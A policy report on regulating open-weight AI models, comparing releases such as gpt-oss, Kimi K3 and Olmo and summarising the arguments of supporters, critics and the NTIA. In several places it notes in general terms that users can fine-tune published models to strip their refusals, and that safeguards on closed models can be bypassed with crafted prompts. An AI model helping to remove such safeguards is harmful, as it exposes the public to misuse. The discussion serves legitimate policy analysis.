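# Openness of AI models weighed against safety, data quality and other aims of regulation

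## What an open AI model makes public, and what regulators want from AI

AI developers differ in how much of their work they make public. Some keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others publish the model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. Publication helps with some of what governments want from AI, such as outside scrutiny and competition between suppliers. But it also makes it harder to prevent misuse and to find someone to hold responsible when the model does damage. Regulators have to decide how to weigh these effects, and whether developers that publish their models should face lighter duties.

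The word "open" covers several different practices. A developer can publish one part of a model and withhold the rest, and each part is useful for different things.

### What a developer can publish

The most important part is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how the model turns a question into an answer, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour through further training, usually with far fewer examples than the original training used. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, studied open models under a 2023 executive order, and its report gives the example of fine-tuning a model on a language that the original data left out. Other changes need no new data. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several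 models into one.

Running or adapting an open model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of those two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The finished model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Someone adapting the model to Swahili and someone removing its refusals both avoid the computing needed to train it.

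The code behind a model includes inference code, which runs the finished model; evaluation code, which lets outsiders repeat the developer's tests; and training code, which shows how the developer filtered the data and trained the model. Someone who has the weights and the inference code can use the model without knowing how it was made.

If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can look for errors, personal information and copyrighted text, and check which languages are neglected. If they also have the training code and enough computing power, they can try to rebuild the model, or change one part of the training and see what difference it makes. Few developers publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, does, and in its *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025 it promised "full traceability back to training data".

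Documentation takes less effort to provide. A model card describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, and a data sheet describes how the developer collected and labelled a dataset. People can use a closed model only through the service of its developer or a licensed partner, but the developer can still publish both documents. A closed model may therefore be better documented than one that anyone can download.

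Finally, the licence states what people may legally do with the files. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Many developers write their own terms instead. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), sorts the added conditions into revenue thresholds above which a company needs a separate agreement, branding requirements, and restrictions on use. Courts have tested few of these terms, and the NTIA warned that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

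### Downloading a model and using it through a service

People use a closed model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on computers that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. It can also correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model.

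Developers that publish weights lose these powers. In the NTIA's words, they "give up control over and visibility into" what users do. A developer can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control distribution. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. It also warned that some businesses would have to build their own safeguards to match those in its service.

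Some users want this independence for the sake of privacy. A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' or customers' details to the developer. Fraudsters who run the model themselves get the same privacy.

In practice, the difference in control between open and closed models is not absolute. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, either with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning the model where the developer offers this through its API. Downloading an open model is also of little use without a machine that can run it. The smaller gpt-oss model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, while the files of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes. The NTIA observed that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal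 tools such as takedown requests can work. Control is therefore hardest to recover over small models, while regulators keep some control over the largest ones through the companies that host them.

A developer can also choose an arrangement between open and closed release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for problems before each step. Kimi K3 had a brief staged release. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot offered the model only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 from everyone.

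### Where the definitions draw the line

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. An open-source AI model is released under a free licence with enough code, and enough information about its data, for others to study, change and share it, though people disagree about how much of each is enough.

The best-known definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It completed version 1.0 in the autumn of 2024. Under that definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release the parameters (chiefly the weights), the complete source code for training and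 running the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

This last item was a compromise. The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". But the developer need only describe data it cannot lawfully share, because, as the Open Source Initiative explained, not all raw data can circulate freely. A model trained partly on confidential medical records could therefore qualify, even though outsiders could not inspect those records. Lambert uses a stricter definition of open source, which requires the weights plus the training data and code. The EU's AI Act has its own legal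 test.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, treats openness as a spectrum. *AI openness*, which presents the OECD's 2025 primer for policymakers, describes a model as a bundle of code, documentation and data (including the weights), each of which a developer can open or restrict to a different degree. The primer still concentrates on open-weight models, for practical reasons. They made up more than half of the foundation models (large models that others build on) commercially available in 2025.

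That choice looks sensible because so few releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. A law that applied only to open-source AI in the full sense would miss nearly all the models under debate.

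### Four releases compared

The models below run from fully closed to fully published.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not published; access through a service | Not published | None for the weights; customers accept terms of service |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) | Published; 2.8 trillion parameters | Not published | Moonshot's own, named "kimi-k3.1-pro" |
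| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | Published; 117 billion parameters | General description only | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (Ai2, December 2025) | Published; 32 billion parameters | Published | Apache 2.0 |

The table shows that a model can have a permissive licence and still be poorly documented. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive licences available, which lets a company change the model and sell the result. But the company cannot check what went into the model. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that checks releases component by component, lists no training data or training code in its *GPT OSS* entry. OpenAI describes the data as trillions of tokens (fragments of words) of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous material, especially about biosecurity.

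Moonshot took a more guarded approach to licensing. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a good deal of further training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a licence specific to that model. K3's own terms, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, show what such a licence can contain. Anyone may use, modify and sell K3 free of charge, subject to two main conditions. If a business offers customers direct access to the model and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

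Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, pointed out that Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, had added only the display requirement to the standard MIT text. The K3 terms fail the Open Source Initiative's test because a large cloud company has to ask permission. They also do little for public safety, because the only rule about how people use the model is that they must obey the law. The other conditions protect Moonshot's income and name.

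Olmo is at the most open end of the range. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, *OLMo*, links to the datasets for both the original training and the fine-tuning, the training code, and data sheets. Ai2 has continued to release fully open models, most recently the five small ones announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. But K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to the leading closed ones, has nearly ninety times as many parameters as Olmo 3.1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. For now, anyone who wants an open model near the frontier has to use one whose training data is not public.

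### What regulators want

Governments regulate AI for several reasons at once. The aims that come up most often in the debate about openness are these:

- Safety means that a model should not cause serious harm, either by malfunctioning or by helping people who intend harm.
- Data quality means that the data used to train and test a system should be accurate, relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.
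- Non-discrimination means that a system should not treat people unfairly because of characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or disability.
- Privacy means that developers and users of AI should handle personal information lawfully and should not expose it.
- Accountability means that some identifiable person or organisation answers for what a system does, and that authorities can get the information they need to establish who.
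- Competition means that new firms can enter the market and customers can change suppliers.

Different parts of a release serve these aims. Publishing weights directly affects competition, because rivals get a working model without paying to train one, and safety, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. It helps less with data quality. Outsiders with the weights can test a model for biased answers, which the OECD counts among the benefits of openness, but they cannot trace a bias to its source without the training data. Publishing weights can also protect or harm privacy. Running a model locally keeps the user's information away from the developer, but the OECD warns that models may have memorised sensitive material, which publication could expose.

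### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta released its first Llama language model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, but by early March the weights had leaked online and Meta could not retrieve them. Meta chose to publish the next version, Llama 2, that July. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, which drew worldwide attention to how strong open-weight models had become. OpenAI followed with gpt-oss in August 2025, though the OECD described the company as having championed the closed approach until then. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has about twenty-four times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. Mozilla looked at the ten models that processed the most text that August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. It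 counted eight open-weight models, seven of them built by Chinese developers.

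## Three views on openness as a matter for regulation

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned a long-running disagreement about open-weight models into a public quarrel among technology companies. Supporters of openness say it helps regulators reach their own aims, because outsiders can inspect the models, rivals can build on them and defenders can use them. Critics want the weights of highly capable models to stay private until developers have shown that the safeguards hold, because nobody can take a release back. A third, more empirical group judges each release by how much it adds to the harm people can already do, rather than judging openness in general. Most of those involved draw on more than one of these views.

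### The case that openness serves regulators' aims

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled K3, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that K3 had unsettled investors and prompted policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They asked the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release.

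The signatories start from open-source software, which supports most of the internet and runs inside the US military and federal agencies. Programmers anywhere can read its code, and the signatories conclude that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They expect the same of AI because people who have the weights can study a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and build protections without asking the developer. A closed model, they argue, can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

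Access through a developer's service is not enough for some of this work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that some research into how a model works internally requires the parameters themselves. A team that tests defences can also imitate attackers more realistically if it has the same model and tools as they do. Speaking from experience, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

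Customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines keep their data private, and they can go on using the model if its developer or a government withdraws it. Those who build on a closed model risk losing access. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) recalled that the US government had switched off Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, six weeks before the letter appeared.

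The signatories' argument about competition extends beyond model developers. If many firms can run the same weights, cloud companies compete to host them, chip makers to run them and software firms to build products on them. Customers can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading closed model only when a task needs it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for enterprise software companies, made the same case in its *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) and was still pressing lawmakers in December (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

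On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If only a few companies hold such models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. With open weights, many teams can look for vulnerabilities at once and fix what they find.

This last argument assumes that attackers would have models about as good even if nobody published weights, and that defenders find and repair faults faster than attackers exploit them. Security teams at large firms can probably make good use of a powerful open model, but a small hospital that takes months to install software updates may not, even if the model that found the flaw was free.

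#### Openness beyond the weights

Some advocates want much more than downloadable weights. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024), written for the Open Technology Institute at the Washington think tank New America, lists five attributes of an open model: open code, a licence that lets others use it, transparency about data and weights, transparency about foreseeable misuse and the measures against it, and technical standards that let users switch between models. Trivedi and Meysenburg are mainly concerned with democratic accountability. They argue that when an AI system informs a decision, someone outside the company should be able to ask how the developer built the system and who made the choices.

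They support this with the history of the internet, which many people could build on freely in its early years. A few large companies came to dominate it, partly because policymakers did not make openness a priority, and many of those companies now lead in AI. Trivedi and Meysenburg fear that policymakers who concentrate on the dangers of open models will keep AI under the control of the same few companies. They therefore oppose broad export controls, licensing requirements and sweeping liability for what others do with a model, but they want governments to monitor the risks better.

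Tracing a bias to its source takes the training data as well as the weights, and Trivedi and Meysenburg call information about that data "a vital first step" in understanding bias. The companies behind the open letter mostly do not meet this standard of openness. Trivedi and Meysenburg also concede that openness only partly solves the problem of explaining a model's decisions, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large model arrives at an answer, even with full access to the model and its training data.

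#### What should the law regulate instead?

BSA wants the law to leave releases alone and "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". A company that uses an AI system to screen loan applications would face the same duties whether the underlying model was open or closed. The proposal suits most everyday harms, because those responsible, like the lender, are usually easy to identify and can change their practices. It works less well against a criminal who downloads a model and hides, or when a harm is so large that punishing someone afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it.

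The advocates acknowledge these drawbacks to varying degrees. BSA grants that malicious actors can misuse open models, as they can closed ones. The signatories of the July letter go further, citing "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. Hedlin (2026) concedes still more in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writing that users can often remove the guardrails easily and that there is no "kill switch".

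Hedlin still thinks an American ban would be a mistake, because Chinese developers would keep publishing open-weight models, people in other countries would keep downloading them, and the United States would have less influence over their safety. He would rather have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. American researchers could then share better safeguards with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects the American and Chinese governments to reach agreement more easily if both have frontier open-weight models to restrain. The plan depends on someone inventing safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which Hedlin presents as a task for the research he wants funded.

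### Who signed the open letter, and who refused

Constantin counted 25 companies on the letter when it appeared. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the list on Microsoft's website had passed 270 signatories. They include chip makers such as AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

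Many signatories stand to profit from open models. As Shepard noted, wider adoption of AI means more sales for Nvidia. Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services, and many backers would like to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI's hold on the market, as The Decoder observed in *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A start-up that pays by the word for a closed model would benefit from a free alternative, whatever its effect on public safety.

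David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, questioned the other side's motives. After the weekend's signatures, he wrote that the whole technology industry except Anthropic "has come out in favor of open source AI". Axios had already named him among critics who saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A safety requirement that a large laboratory can easily afford may stop a smaller rival from releasing anything. Rules that single out open weights would also protect companies that sell access to closed models from their cheapest competitors.

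Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from such rules. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the most common charge against the company, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts can be true if the lobbying was for narrower measures. Amodei openly favours action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The signatories consider distillation a normal technique and want the law to deal with unlawful copying case by case. Both sides have so much money at stake that the number of signatories is weak evidence about who is right.

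### The case for holding weights back

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave an early statement of the opposing view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They accepted that open-source development had so far brought large net benefits to both software and AI. But they worried that developers were likely to build models soon that might be so dangerous that the risks of releasing them openly would outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should keep such models closed, at least at first.

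Seger and colleagues also asked which benefits of openness require publishing a model's weights. Without publishing them, a company can give selected researchers deep access to the model, pay outsiders to report flaws, share its profits more widely or let the public take part in decisions about the model. They doubted that the comparison with open-source software fully holds, because programmers can usually repair a faulty program more easily than anyone can remove a dangerous ability from a model. Under their proposal, however, researchers would depend on the permission of the company they were studying, and a start-up would still have to buy its AI from a competitor.

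#### The argument from irreversibility

The case for caution begins with the fact that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take back a published one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes publication as having "no undo button". Washington was able to switch off Fable 5, but no government could do the same to a model already on thousands of private computers. Customers regard the possibility of a shutdown as a danger of closed models, but for someone worried about misuse it is their main advantage.

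Losing the power of recall matters more because publishing a model also removes the other controls that a service gives developers, and users can undo the protections trained into the model. Tse and colleagues stress that not every criminal needs to be an expert to do this, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

A further difficulty is that nobody knows at release everything a model will make possible, because other people will train it further and connect it to new tools. Even if tests show that a model is harmless in March, a regulator may know little about what someone will have made of it by October. If a developer wrongly withholds a safe model, the public loses its benefits for some months, whereas the danger from wrongly publishing a dangerous one lasts for as long as people keep copies and find them useful.

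This reasoning supports delay only if the developer learns something while it waits, for instance by testing the model or by giving software companies time to repair flaws that the model can find. Otherwise it will face the same decision later with no better evidence. The case for delay also depends on whether anyone else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated version of R1, with few constraints, that outscored Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, but Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a model of comparable general ability from being published.

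Özcan and colleagues see this as a reason to adopt common standards. Supporters of openness can use the same facts to argue that restraint achieves little. Who is right depends on how many developers are close to the frontier and whether one government, or several together, can bind them all.

The two sides also want different kinds of evidence before the law intervenes. The companies behind the July letter want regulators to act on demonstrated harms. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the next model is safe, and that society may discover it has crossed a dangerous threshold only after the model has been released. Waiting for proof of harm may leave a regulator too late to prevent it, but acting on possible future harm could justify restricting almost any model.

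#### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportionate to demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded set safety thresholds but promised clear scientific benefits, its developer would let only researchers with verified credentials download it. The proposal borrows from medicine, where collections such as the UK Biobank share sensitive health data with approved users under security rules.

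Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they experiment with a model without handling the weights. Verified downloads could leak, as the first Llama did, but researchers using a sandbox would have no copy of the weights to leak. However, a sandbox may not allow every experiment they want to run.

Government institutes that test AI would develop the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about a model's safety. They put little trust in licences. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but Chinese users allegedly adapted them for military purposes.

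The proposal would be expensive to run, because someone has to check credentials, maintain the sandboxes and watch for abuse. Formal international standards also take longer to write than new models take to appear. More seriously, Özcan and colleagues also admit that models may become so capable that no open tier is safe for them, "leaving most of the world without access". A researcher in Nairobi would then depend on decisions made in California or Beijing, which is the concentration of power that supporters of openness fear.

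#### Lower danger thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues turned the general idea into a procedure in November 2026. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. So a developer with a commercial interest in openness helped write rules under which it would sometimes have to withhold its weights. Their framework begins with a long account of the benefits of open release, which they do not oppose.

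Under their approach, assessors judge a closed model as its developer intends to run it, with monitoring and refusals in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training. Because more people can access and alter an open model, it should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For example, a certain level of skill in planning cyberattacks might be tolerable in a model offered through a monitored service but not in one that anyone can download and change.

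Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four factors together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables those people to do, and how well society can withstand the damage. Attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools for getting round safeguards, through skilled developers and professional teams, to organisations with resources like those of the original developer. A public release makes the model available to all of them at once. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb.

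The result puts each model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering the model through an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until a new assessment. If the model is already public, others have to limit the damage, since the developer cannot withdraw it.

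Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in a sequence like the yellow zone's. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Two features of the procedure will be difficult for regulators. First, Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement instead of a separate numerical test for each factor, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Second, the procedure allows for society's resilience, which varies between countries, but a released model reaches every country at once. A country with well-defended hospitals and power stations might safely absorb a model that another country could not. The framework also leaves out the danger of humans losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence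 that publishing weights increases it.

#### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei accepts the irreversibility argument but draws a milder conclusion than a presumption against release. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the July signatories that they widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argues that banning American companies from using them would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities make.

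Amodei disagrees with the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Attackers have less of an advantage in software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. An argument about open weights that holds for cyberattacks may therefore fail for biological attacks.

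Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without that cooperation, American developers would submit to tests while other developers published untested models that anyone in the United States could download.

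### Judging each release by its marginal risk

The marginal-risk approach assesses the risk a release adds, rather than judging openness in general. Its best-known version comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published in 2024. They observed that people often show only that an open model can help with some harm, which is also true of a library or a search engine. A regulator needs to know how much worse the release makes things, given what people can already do and how others already protect themselves.

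Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps, which a regulator could apply to fraudulent emails as follows:

1. Identify the threat. The regulator specifies who would send the emails, to whom, and what the model would do for them.
2. Establish the existing risk. It finds out how much of this fraud happens without open models, including fraud that people commit with closed ones.
3. Establish the existing defences. Spam filters, bank checks and wary customers already stop many attempts.
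4. Look for evidence of added risk. The regulator compares results with and without the new model, after those defences have done their work.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Email companies might retrain their filters in days, or find that they no longer work at all.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see what would change the conclusion.

The method can count against a release as well as for it. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of the time, and a regulator would need to repeat the assessment as models improve. They also found that existing research was not good enough to measure the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks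 and biological weapons. People who disagreed about open models were often making different assumptions about this unmeasured risk.

Trivedi and Meysenburg, who favour openness, want governments to monitor marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds. The NTIA wanted the same in its report on open models. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most scrutiny, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one that is well behind would get lighter measures. The idea appeals to people with different instincts because it ties the burden of regulation to the added harm.

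Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some serious harm, and 2% succeed. A developer publishes a new model, and tests indicate that the success rate will rise to 2.5%. Successful attacks would then rise from 20 to 25 a year, so the marginal risk is 5 a year. Even if criminals use the model in all 25, counting them all would overstate its effect, because 20 would have happened without it. The regulator has to decide whether the model's benefits to everyone else justify the 5 additional attacks.

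This calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000. If the model makes it easier to try, more people may do so. With 1,400 attempts and the same success rate of 2.5%, there would be 35 successes, and the release would have added 15 instead of 5. A laboratory test that compares how well people perform with and without a model measures the success rate, but it cannot show how many people will try.

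Assessors can also disagree about what counts as already available. Suppose a new open model has the same dangerous skill as the best closed model. If criminals can easily get round the closed model's safeguards, they already have access to the skill, and the open release adds little risk. The release adds a lot if those safeguards work. An estimate of an open model's marginal risk therefore depends partly on how well other companies protect their closed models. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

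#### When small additions accumulate

A more fundamental objection concerns repeated releases. Suppose five developers in the same invented example publish models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by half a percentage point.

| Release | Successes before | Successes after | Added by this release | Increase on the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25% |
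| 2 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 17% |
| 4 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 14% |
| 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 13% |

Each release adds only 5 successes, but together they raise the total from 20 to 45. A regulator who approved the first model because it added so little would have to approve the others on the same grounds. If the regulator judged by percentage increase, each model would look safer than the last, because earlier releases had raised the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, also warns that small increases can compound. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, a regulator who notices the trend at the fifth release can refuse only the fifth.

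Supporters of the marginal approach have two good replies. First, the table assumes that every model gives criminals something new. If the five models have similar abilities, the first adds 5 successes and the rest may add almost none, because criminals already have what they need. Second, those defending against the criminals also respond between releases. If they prevent 3 of the 5 extra successes each time, the total after five releases is 30 instead of 45. Kapoor and colleagues include that adjustment in their fifth step.

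These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. When each model is more capable than the last, a regulator who looks only at what the latest one adds will miss the total. The regulator can avoid this by also recording conditions at a fixed starting point, and comparing each release with those as well as with last month's. Similarly, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release.

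A limit on the total would reward whoever released first and protect them from later competitors. If the regulator in the example set a ceiling of 35 successes, the first three developers could publish but the fourth could not, although its model adds exactly as much as each of theirs did. The limit would also require an authority to keep count across countries, and no such authority exists for worldwide releases.

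### Four questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of competition, or who should bear the consequences of a mistake. But much of it is about four questions that evidence can help to settle.

The argument for withholding weights assumes that users can easily remove a model's safeguards. If developers found safeguards that survived determined tampering, they still could not take back a published model, but it would be much less dangerous. If nobody can build such safeguards, Hedlin's plan for safer open models has no basis, and assessors have to treat every published model as though it had none.

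Supporters and critics of openness disagree about how much danger releasing a model adds. Supporters expect attackers to have comparable tools anyway, while critics expect a release to give many people abilities that only a few had before. The added danger may differ between fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it will change as the capability gap between open and closed models widens or narrows.

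**Scrutiny of data and bias.** Accountability is one of the oldest arguments for openness, and its strength depends on what outsiders can learn from a release. If they can find and correct unfair or unreliable behaviour with the weights alone, regulators lose a useful check on models by discouraging publication. But if outsiders also need the training data, most current open-weight releases offer less accountability than their supporters promise, and a law could require developers to share the data without releasing the weights.

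**Accountability.** BSA would hold organisations responsible for how they use a model. That works if authorities can identify whoever caused the harm, and if that party could have prevented it. But if a developer publishes a model, someone in another country removes its safeguards, and an anonymous user causes harm with it, the developer may be the only party a court can easily find, even though it lost control of the model on release.

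## What assessments made for governments and regulators have concluded

Between July 2024 and early 2026, the US Commerce Department, France's data protection authority, staff at the US competition regulator, the OECD, a German research institute and an international panel of scientists published assessments that deal with open models. None of them called for a general ban on publishing model weights. But they examined quite different things, and some had little evidence about the dangers that critics fear most.

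### The NTIA's advice to keep watch

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to advise him on policy. The department's NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), draws largely on that feedback and existing research. It is a good guide to what experts believed in mid-2024 but contains little new measurement.

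The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use" models. These have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, either as they stand or after easy modification. In practice the NTIA drew the line at 10 billion parameters. Within that group, it counted only risks and benefits that met three conditions:

- Open weights had to make a difference compared with closed ones.
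- Large models had to make a difference compared with smaller ones and with other technology, such as search engines.
- Future releases had to add something to what was already public.

The last condition makes sense for a policy on releases, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. But researchers mostly study existing models, and their results reveal little about future ones. The NTIA warned that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released a dangerous model.

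The NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. The NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that fraudulent emails and similar deception might be the most significant near-term danger.

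The NTIA's report was far more definite about sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. Open models had made such images cheap and quick to produce, in numbers that could overwhelm the police and the staff of online platforms. The NTIA concluded that open models added to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology. The image generators responsible were smaller than the models its inquiry covered. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters. A rule for large models would therefore not have applied to the models that caused the clearest harm the NTIA found.

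The findings on bias were mixed. Someone can fine-tune an open model to remove its protections against biased answers and then use it in a lending or medical system that nobody monitors. But open weights also let more researchers and civil rights groups test a model. The same federal civil rights laws apply to a company whether it uses an open or a closed model. The NTIA wanted more research on whether openness substantially changes the risk of discrimination.

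The NTIA thought that outside auditors need a model's weights for most useful tests, but that a thorough test requires more than the weights. It did not settle how much personal information models memorise from their training data.

The NTIA also warned that open weights might give an impression of competition while a few companies kept control of most of the computing power and talent. Open weights help firms that build products on top of a model, but they do not supply the computing power to train a rival. Meta expected to have 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

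#### Three policies and a warning system

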